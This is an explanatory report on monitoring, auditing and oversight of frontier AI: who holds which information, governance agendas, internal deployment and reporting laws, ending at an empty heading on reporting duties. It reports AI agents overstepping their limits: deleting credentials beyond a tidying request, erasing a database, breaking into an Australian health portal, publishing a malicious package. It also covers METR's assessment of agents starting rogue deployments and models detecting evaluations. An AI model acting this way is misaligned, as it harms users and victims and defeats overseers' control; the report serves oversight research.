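# Monitoring and oversight of advanced AI systems: the governance questions

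## What monitoring, auditing and oversight mean, and who can see what

Monitoring and oversight of advanced AI are the ways companies, governments and independent experts watch AI models, check what developers claim about them, and correct or stop them when something goes wrong. Governance research asks who should do the watching, what they may look at, how far anyone can trust their findings, and what gives them the right to act. Advanced AI here means frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models within one year of the state of the art on a broad range of capability tests, so a model drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it.

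Brundage and colleagues sort the harms that auditors should look for into four kinds. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack. The second is unintended behaviour, where the system makes an error or pursues the wrong goal and harms the user, the user's property or somebody else. The third is a failure of information security that lets outsiders steal a model or its users' data. The fourth is wider social harm that builds up through ordinary use, such as addiction to AI. Evidence of these harms appears in different places. Misuse may show in the record of what a user asked, and theft in a company's access logs, but dependence on a chatbot may become visible only across many people and many months.

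### From training to use

A frontier model is a very large neural network, made of simple processing units stacked in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

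When a user types a request, the network converts the text into numbers and passes them through its layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one request to the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the layers build up from simple features to abstract ones. For example, the first layers of an image model may detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Because training produces these features without anyone specifying them, even the developer has no list of what each activation represents.

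Bengio and colleagues divide the making of an AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that material. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and developers alternate this work with tests until the results meet their specifications. Engineers next build the model into a system by adding components such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5. The developer then deploys the system, making it available for use. After deployment, the developer tracks how the system performs and keeps updating it, so the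 system people use in June may differ from the one testers examined in March.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark that people grind and then drown. A model without the reasoning step answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning model writes down a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compares each with the clues and settles on the coffee bean. The chain of thought appeals to overseers because it is in ordinary language, whereas the activations are long lists of numbers.

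An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, through software called scaffolding. It plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans the next step, often with little human involvement. Its errors can change somebody's files, unlike a chatbot's wrong sentence, which a reader can ignore.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model inside the company, often before public release and sometimes without any release. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models trained to comply with any request. These internal versions may also have permissions that no outside customer gets, such as changing experimental code or starting the training of another model.

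### Four practices and one deleted file

A small accident can show how evaluation, monitoring, audit and oversight differ. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than the user asked. In its main example, a user casually tells a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two files are trash and two belong to the project. The fifth, an old backup, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live database. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, deleted all five. Three of the four agent products that the researchers compared on such a request destroyed the credentials. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked for anything harmful, and the tidying got done. Similar accidents have happened outside the laboratory. The paper cites an agent that erased the production database of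 the company PocketOS, along with its backup, in 2026.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run under set conditions. Most evaluations of coding agents score whether the agent finished the task, so the run that wiped the credentials would count as a complete success. Qu and colleagues therefore built an evaluation specifically for unauthorised actions, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. An action counts against the agent if the user did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a location the researchers had marked as sensitive.

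Their most useful finding is that the wording of a test prompt can change whether an agent oversteps. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. When the researchers removed that passage and left the rest of the prompt identical, it overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios. A tester who had kept the passage would have missed this behavior, which appeared under more ordinary instructions. The surrounding software matters as well. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product built around it. A good score for a model is therefore weak evidence about an agent that uses it.

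Monitoring is continuing observation of an AI system, its users or its developer to detect problems as they arise. The US standards agency NIST uses the word for any measurement of a system, continuous or not, once the system is at least partly in operation. NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests before release are not enough: testers work in controlled settings, a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

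A monitor that logs every command would record the deletion of the credentials as it happened, but if it only records, it would not prevent the loss. A monitor that checks whether the servers are running would miss the deletion. A filter for harmful requests would miss it too, because the request was harmless. Command logs can also miss actions. Qu and colleagues needed two recorders because some of the agents' built-in tools read and change files without using the command line, where the first recorder was placed.

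In an audit, someone who did not build the system checks it against stated claims or standards. Suppose the agent's developer states that its product always asks before deleting anything outside the task. An auditor could test the product, inspect its default settings, read customers' complaints and interview the staff who decided how often the agent should pause. This might reveal something that no test or log could, such as that managers knew about the deletions and shipped the product anyway. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. An audit is also limited by the claim or standard it uses. If neither mentions the limits of a user's permission, an agent that deletes credentials can pass.

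Oversight combines observation with the authority and means to correct or stop what is observed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervention, and adds that overseers must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. Its framework has three layers, each of which would deal with the deleted file differently. In real-time oversight, the user sees the agent's request to delete the backup and refuses it. In systemic oversight, the product team notices a pattern of such deletions and changes the default settings. In compliance oversight, an officer finds that the deletions breach a contract or regulation and requires a correction.

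The experiment by Qu and colleagues gives some support to the real-time layer. OpenHands, a product that stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. The four products also differ in other ways, so pausing may not explain the whole gap. A pause also helps little if the user approves everything. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control that arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

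### Who holds which information

Each of these practices needs information, and no party has all of it, though the developer has the most. It holds the weights, can record activations and chains of thought, and knows the training data, the test results and which models its own staff are using. It can see less after a model is released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that monitoring after release draws on: how other firms integrate and use the model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and effects follow. Rao and colleagues note that a developer may know little about any of these unless the businesses that build on its model monitor them and report back.

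Many customers use AI models through a cloud provider rather than directly from the developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a service called Bedrock that offers companies models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the service keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. Automated systems search that traffic for abuse, and AWS staff may review what the systems flag. AWS does not pass the stored traffic to Anthropic, so Anthropic may never see a suspicious exchange with its own model. Cloud providers can also see how much computing power each customer uses, so *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed them as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, focusing on customers whose usage passes thresholds relevant to frontier AI. The proposal is less useful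 where an AI company runs its own data centres, because no independent provider is there to act as the intermediary.

Business customers know what their staff and agents are working on, and many do not want the developer to know. In 2026 this became an open disagreement about data storage. Some attacks cannot be detected from any single conversation. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Anthropic concluded that it had to keep business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days. OpenAI began testing a system that sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text.

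Anthropic then partly accommodated its customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a scheme in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the scheme entered public beta in November 2026. The scheme is well suited to cases of stolen credentials, where the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to act. It looks weaker when the customer's own people are behind the misuse, because the alert then goes to the organisation at fault.

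An individual user sees the request, the reply and whatever the agent reports about its work. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder might not discover that credentials are missing until the database stops accepting connections. Outside researchers can usually send inputs to a public product and study the outputs. Some get deeper access, but Brundage and colleagues found that this mostly happens under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) likewise reports that outsiders have only limited information about how agents are designed and tested for safety.

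Regulators see mainly what the law requires companies to send them. Kwon and Casper reviewed the rules as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, require confidential summaries of risk but not the evaluation data behind them. Neither law gives officials an independent way to verify the summaries. The EU requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market, but for a system that stays inside the company, the main document is a general description of the company's safety framework.

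### Why the imbalance is a governance problem

The people who bear the risks of frontier AI cannot check the claims of the companies that create those risks, and the companies have commercial reasons to judge their own precautions sufficient. Brundage and colleagues write that this pressures internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. They add that if buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a careful developer pays for safety while a careless competitor makes the same promises at lower cost.

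Publishing everything would be a poor remedy. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies need to protect trade secrets to some extent, and Brundage and colleagues note that a detailed account of a model's safeguards can help people break them. Usage logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. Even when information can be disclosed, it is useful only if the people who receive it can interpret it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary by the think tank interface of work by more than 30 experts, finds that policymakers lack both the technical information to see where they should intervene and the tools to carry out many of the policies already proposed.

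Outsiders know least about internal deployment. A model used only by staff generates none of the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public product does, whether or not its maker cooperates. Yet such a model can do serious damage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility that a misaligned or compromised model used for AI research could manipulate safety research. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, without visibility into development, a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained and released before any government official knew it existed.

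Kwon and Casper call the resulting difficulty circular, because oversight requires information that companies would only have to disclose if oversight already existed. They compare AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. Their clearest example is a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 that would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights. Officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no reason to investigate one over a system used only inside the company.

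## The questions governance researchers ask

AI governance is the study of the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Since 2018, researchers in the field have published several research agendas, which are lists of questions they hope others will help answer. Some of these researchers want AI development to continue under better supervision, some want governments to be able to halt it, and others want regulators to deal first with harms that AI already causes. Despite these different aims, their questions about oversight fall into six groups: what to monitor, what access monitors should have, how reliable monitoring is, who should do it, what gives them the right to do it, and what should happen as a result.

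### From world institutions to a map of the field

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, asked what a leading AI laboratory, its rivals and governments would need to have ready if the laboratory expected to reach superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks, partly because markets are less likely to deal with them and partly because the intended readers already gave them priority. The agenda has three clusters of questions: what is technically possible, how firms and governments will compete or cooperate, and what arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate well.

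When leading the race to develop advanced AI is worth a great deal, each competitor is tempted to cut back on safety. An agreement to slow down is hard to keep unless each side can monitor the others, so Dafoe counts quick, public verification among the conditions that make cooperation more likely.

Dafoe then describes four possible international bodies, each more powerful than the one before. A safety agency would only set standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization would also check compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions. A stronger institution could enforce its own rulings. The most powerful body, modelled on the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the 1940s for nuclear materials, would control the dangerous technology itself and hold a monopoly on it.

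Dafoe thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The questions about the stronger bodies are mostly about power. Why would great powers submit to an inspector, and how could anyone keep so strong an institution from becoming totalitarian? This passage hardly mentions what an inspector would examine.

Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), sorts the field's research by whether it clarifies the problem, identifies who could act and by what means, or recommends policies. Maas found more organised work describing the problem than drafting concrete proposals, and estimated that the review covered at most about 70% of the research on many of its topics.

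The review's most useful idea for monitoring is the strategic parameter, a feature of the world that largely determines what kind of governance problem AI poses. Examples include how soon dangerous abilities will arrive and who will build the systems. According to Maas, many disputes about what to do stem from different views of these parameters. For instance, inspecting data centres looks practical if only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, but much less so if thousands can.

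The Oxford centre where Dafoe wrote, now called GovAI, has since moved towards practical procedure. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists frameworks for third-party compliance reviews among its recent work.

### A grid of technical problems

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the 2024 paper by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues that the think tank interface summarised, addresses the part of the problem that engineers might solve. One example is watermarking, which uses hidden signals to mark text or images as AI-made. A government may want to require watermarks, but nobody has shown that watermarks in text reliably survive attempts to remove them.

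The researchers arrange such problems in a grid. The rows are capacities, things people who govern AI need to be able to do, and the columns are targets, the parts of AI they might apply those capacities to: data, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), models, and deployment. They pair four capacities with each target separately, which gives 16 cells. The table shows one problem from each cell.

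| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful or unlawful training data | Tell AI training from other computing work | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Let outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Give researchers enough computing power | Let outsiders examine models | Let outsiders study records of use |
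| Verification | Confirm which data a model learned from | Confirm where chips are and what they ran | Confirm a model's claimed properties | Confirm that an audit covers the system in use |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft of models | Detect attempts to defeat safeguards |

Assessment, such as trying to find out what data a model learned from, is easy to confuse with verification, such as testing a developer's claim that it learned from a particular dataset. Two more capacities, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, apply to every target at once. Operationalisation turns principles and laws into technical requirements. Ecosystem monitoring follows the AI field as a whole, including its supply chains, incidents and likely developments. Watching a single model or company belongs elsewhere in the grid, for example under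 access to records of use.

The cell for verification and deployment contains the problem of verifiable audits. Because developers keep updating their products, a customer cannot tell whether the model that answers is the one an auditor found safe. In a possible solution described by Reuel and colleagues, the developer loads the whole system, including any processing of inputs and outputs, into secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer that can certify what software is running inside them. After the audit, the enclaves issue a certificate for that exact system, and the certificate goes into a public registry. The customer then requests a certificate with each answer and checks that it matches the registered one, which it will not if the developer has changed anything.

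The problem remains unsolved for several reasons. Developers may update a system more often than auditors can re-examine it, and even a harmless update would break the match with the audited version. All testing and use would have to run inside enclaves, and the extra computation would limit the method to a few critical systems. Customers would need a check as easy to use as a browser's warning about an insecure website. It is also unclear whether the arrangement would stop an auditor from copying the weights. Finally, a perfect match would show only that the auditor examined this system, so a careless audit would also earn a valid certificate.

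Verifying how compute is used is also difficult because someone has to prove that something did not happen. The owner of a large data centre may want to show a regulator that nobody used its chips to train an unreported frontier model, without exposing customers' data or trade secrets. Under one proposal, developers would save hashes (short digital fingerprints) of a model's weights at several points during training, along with a record of how the training went. A verifier could then use a neutral cluster of computers to check that the recorded process produces those weights. If the declared work accounts for the chips' time, they would have had little capacity left for an unreported run.

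To make these tools work, engineers would have to handle the randomness in training, build a cluster that both sides trust, and find a way to authenticate the records that is efficient enough for the largest models. Reuel and colleagues warn that some versions of the tools could give a regulator far-reaching control over AI chips. They suggest that careful design could limit this power, for example by relying on data that owners submit voluntarily instead of remote monitoring.

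The paper attaches 101 example questions to the grid and takes no position on which policies are desirable. It leaves out organisational processes as a target because the difficulties there are mostly not technical. The grid therefore covers how to verify an audit but not who should appoint the auditor.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* fills part of this gap by identifying, for each problem, who should act and why the problem persists. A problem may persist because experts have not reached a consensus, because frontier AI does not fit established risk management, or because people broadly agree on what to do but fail to do it. The paper lists auditors' level of access as a matter without consensus, and their independence from the companies they examine as a failure of implementation. Further research could help settle how much access auditors should get, but keeping them independent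 depends more on someone paying for it and enforcing it.

### How the six questions depend on one another

Deciding what to monitor has to come early, and it is difficult. Many rules select models by the amount of computation used to train them, but Reuel and colleagues point out that a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one. They ask which properties of a system would better indicate risk. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, has drawn up 12 questions and 45 sub-questions about AI agents alone. It suggests monitoring and controlled trials as a first step while their effects remain uncertain.

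Oversight could also cover how companies make decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that frontier AI has no single centre of control, and calls on laboratories to publish a governance map and a register of decisions. These would give competitors information about how a company is run but little about what its models can do.

The access an overseer needs depends on what they are monitoring. Black-box access, which lets an examiner send inputs to a model and read its outputs, may be enough to discover that the model gives dangerous advice. White-box access lets an examiner inspect the weights and activations or run analyses on them. Reuel and colleagues ask what kinds of audit are possible at each level of access between these two, and how much each increase in access adds to the risk of theft. With either kind of access, an overseer still needs documents and interviews to learn what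 managers decided.

The access testers have also limits how reliable their tests are. A model that shows no dangerous ability in a test may lack it, or the tester may have failed to bring it out. Reuel and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can establish only a lower bound on the harm a model could cause. They ask how testers could measure the thoroughness of their tests and find what the tests miss. They also warn that a licensing system built on weak tests could create a false sense of security without making products safe.

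How reliable a finding must be depends on what somebody will do with it. Possible responses to a flaw in a released model include limiting how often people can use it, removing a feature, or shutting the model down, which could disrupt every service that relies on it. A doubtful alarm may justify a request for documents, but a shutdown calls for much stronger evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, suggests following a first monitor's alarm with a more expensive and more reliable check, such as a visit by inspectors. For agents, the overseer also needs a way to intervene, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing their risks.

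The demand for reliable findings also limits who can do the work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous external evaluations, so a rule that requires them also concentrates power in those organisations. *Who Can Say No?* proposes two forms of oversight that need no laboratory. Legislatures would attach questions about control to the money they grant for AI programmes, and large investors would ask the same questions before committing funds. Anthropic (2026) asks in its research institute's agenda how well AI systems can govern other AI systems, and where people have a comparative advantage or the law requires them to take part.

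The more power an overseer has, the more important it is to ask what gives it the right to oversee. A voluntary reviewer who can only publish an opinion needs much less authority than an inspector who can close a data centre. Hardware that exposes secret training runs could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips lawfully. MIRI's team asks how to secure a shutdown mechanism against people who would use it to seize power.

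The answers to the six questions constrain one another, so working through them once in order is not enough. For example, a proposal for heavier penalties reopens the question of reliability, which may reopen the question of access. Much depends on the overseer's ultimate goal, on which the agendas differ.

### Three aims and the monitoring each requires

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes that AI development will continue. It describes an evidence dilemma in which officials may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. The report recommends the approach behind California's SB 53, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and public bodies check them. The open questions are which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a company's safety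 framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

Monitoring meant to inform policy has to produce evidence that officials can compare and learn from. It can miss some things and still be useful, because each round of evidence can improve the next policy. That reasoning is weaker where a single failure would be irreversible. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research, which could sharply speed up progress.

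In its agenda, Anthropic asks what measurements could track the speed of AI research and give early warning of AI systems improving themselves. It also asks how to run a "fire drill" for company leaders, boards and governments. Other questions are where anyone could intervene to slow runaway acceleration if it had begun, and whether governments or companies should hold that power. Anthropic promises to publish more about how AI speeds up the company's own work. That would give outsiders information they lack today, but Anthropic would still be reporting on itself and choosing what to publish.

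MIRI's team begins with a much darker forecast. It considers catastrophe, including human extinction, a likely result of the present course, and lists about 400 questions under four scenarios. In one, governments continue to regulate AI companies lightly. In another, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In a third, rival states hold back each other's projects by threatening sabotage. The team regards these three as unacceptably dangerous and favours the fourth, an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Governments could build an Off Switch now without deciding to use it.

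An Off Switch would require far more monitoring than disclosure laws do. Observers would have to find undeclared chips, including some in military facilities, and keep watch for years or even decades. If using models could also be dangerous, they would have to monitor use as well as training. The task could grow over time, since better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with fewer chips. The team therefore asks how much computing power governments would need to watch at a minimum, and how they could do so without reading everyone's data. It also asks how to balance missed dangers against false alarms, and leans towards accepting more false alarms because it thinks a halt that comes too late could mean the loss of everything.

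The team argues that people who doubt the danger of extinction should still want this capacity, because it would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI abilities. It concedes that the plan would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. It also rates the risk that the plan would lock in bad political conditions as medium. The wider benefits may justify some preparation, but the case for decades of worldwide chip surveillance depends mainly on the forecast of catastrophe.

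Other researchers reject that forecast as a guide to policy. In *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separates real safety concerns from extinction claims that the institute calls unsubstantiated. The institute's directors, Kak and Myers West, had earlier called US lawmakers' nine "insight forums" on AI an industry-dominated stalling tactic and urged enforceable law instead. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Impact Report* includes biological weapons among its concerns, but also covers fraud, biased biometric systems and the psychological harm that AI companions may cause. It recommends independent audits, rights-based regulation, and adversarial testing by people from many parts of the world.

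Monitoring for present harms has to track effects on people more than chips. A register of data centres will not show that a face-recognition system fails more often for one group than another. Overseers need complaints, records of what happened to different groups, and the cooperation of the people affected. These harms are also difficult to measure. Reuel and colleagues note that simple numerical measures of fairness do not capture the unequal effects of AI on different communities, and that testing a model across many languages is slow and expensive because it requires speakers of each.

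Khlaaf also argues that risk assessment is an established field with rigorous methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* partly agrees, finding that some safety practices for frontier AI depart from established risk management or may even undermine it. But it adds that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models, so the older methods need adapting. Nuclear engineers, for example, use fault trees to trace an accident back to its causes and event trees to trace a failure forward to its possible outcomes. Researchers have begun to adapt both techniques to frontier AI, where possible failures are much harder to list because the same model can write software, advise a patient or operate somebody's computer.

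## What should be watched: models, agents and companies

Overseers can watch a single model, an agent at work, the computing power a developer uses, or the whole company. Their choice determines which failures they can notice. Those who test a model before release will learn little about an agent that the developer's staff started running months earlier, and those who count chips will learn even less about how models or agents behave.

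### Models, agents and chips

Rules are easier to write for models than for agents or companies, because a model has a name, a release date and a set of weights that testers can examine. But the same weights can power a chatbot that only answers questions and a research agent that edits code. The weights may also change inside a company. Kwon and Casper describe how staff can keep retraining a model on the company's own data, connect it to other models and split it into variants for different jobs. A test of the original model then gives less and less information about what is running.

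Monitoring agents brings an overseer closer to the harm, since agents take the actions that delete files or break into websites. However, a step that looks harmless in one agent's log may be part of something larger. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk when an AI system can call on other systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter later models. Overseers also have a great deal to watch. The Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

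Compute is physical, so outsiders can estimate it without the developer's help. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. These totals do not show how the chips were used, so Epoch AI had to rely on reported figures to work out that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users.

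A register of data-centre owners would understate how many chips some developers use, because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, those developers mostly rent their chips from other companies. Epoch AI also estimated that five leading developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, so monitoring only those five would probably miss most of it.

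### The case for watching the whole company

The argument for company-wide monitoring is that risk depends on how models, hardware and decisions combine. A model that tends to overstep may do less damage in a sealed environment where staff read the logs than a better-behaved model that has wide permissions and whose work nobody checks. The research team may know about a model's tendencies, the security team about its permissions, and the managers about the deadline that led them to skip a review. An outsider who examines only the model would miss the permissions and the skipped review.

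METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, announced a plan to assess AI developers as whole companies instead of assessing their models one at a time. The first results came in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

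METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Testing a model can show what it can do and give some evidence of what it might attempt. Whether an attempt would succeed depends on the company's security and monitoring, which testing the model alone cannot measure. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to product launches, so it can cover models not yet released to customers.

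One objection is the work involved. METR had no established template to follow, and staff at all four companies put substantial effort into the pilot. Kwon and Casper add that the burden of continuing oversight grows with its intensity.

An assessor who is allowed to look at everything still has to decide what matters. METR let the companies redact confidential details and usually flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Companies could also have left the pilot without anyone announcing it.

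The standards are vague too. METR's finding depends on what counts as "small" or "highly robust", and two competent assessors could disagree about either. METR itself wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public. These objections are serious if a regulator wants to use such an assessment to fine a company or refuse it a licence, but less so if the aim is to find out where to inspect more closely.

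### Internal deployment and the rules that reach it

Kwon and Casper trace the blind spot around internal deployment to product regulation, in which a company develops a product and then sells it, and most duties begin with the sale. A model that helps build its successor does not fit that sequence. The company already relies on the model's work but can still describe it as research, and there may be no specific day when experimental use becomes dependence.

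The table shows which parts of the main laws and proposals cover internal use, according to Kwon and Casper's review. AIREA is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025.

| Rule | Reaches internal use | Begins only at release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; reports of serious incidents | Detailed report on the model |
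| California's SB 53 | Safety framework covering internal use; confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports | Public transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same duties, plus registration of large developers every two years | Public transparency report |
| AIREA (proposed) | Duty to hand over code, data and weights on request | Ban on deploying a model without complying |

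The EU entry depends on an untested legal interpretation. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. One of the Act's explanatory recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most models in serious internal use would come under the Act this way. They also think the Act's exemption for scientific research should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up commercial development.

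California and New York address internal use more directly. Their laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results.

Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may have very different abilities, although the company could have classed each change as minor. Officials might not learn of this until the next quarterly summary.

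Under AIREA, a company that kept its model in-house would still have to cooperate with officials, but the ban on deployment would not apply to it. The company could keep breaking the law for years unless it released the model or an employee came forward. SB 53 gives some protection to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on what they have done about a concern. The RAISE Act had no equivalent when Kwon and Casper reviewed it.

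Kwon and Casper consider two ways to decide when duties should begin. Regulators could look at how a system is used, including whether the company relies on it for important work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closely related to the risk, but regulators would depend on the company to report honestly. Alternatively, duties could begin once a model has used a certain amount of compute in operation. That would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

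### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that its models accessed Australian government sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

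Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a search through billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

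Different kinds of monitoring would have shortened different parts of the delay. An automatic check on which outside systems the agent was contacting could have raised an alarm while the agent was still running. A duty to notify the victim by a fixed deadline would have shortened the 29 days. A dedicated government contact for AI incidents, with instructions on whom to alert, would probably have saved most of the remaining time. A test before public release would have come too late, because the breach happened during training.

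Anthropic also found its cases by searching past records. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reported that the search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own models. Anthropic announced three incidents a week later. In one, a Claude model got into a production database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets.

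Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident that happened in January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

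Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found no further cases as serious. A test that is supposed to be offline should produce no outside traffic, so a simple alarm on any such traffic might have exposed the error on the day of the test.

The fourth incident supports company-wide review in particular, because no examination of the model would have revealed the problem. Anthropic did not fully know which of its own tests had reached the internet, and it discovered this while preparing records for an outsider.

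In a separate case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute itself published a report on the incident on 4 August, so the public did not have to wait for the developer to search its own archives.

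### Reporting duties in California and the EU

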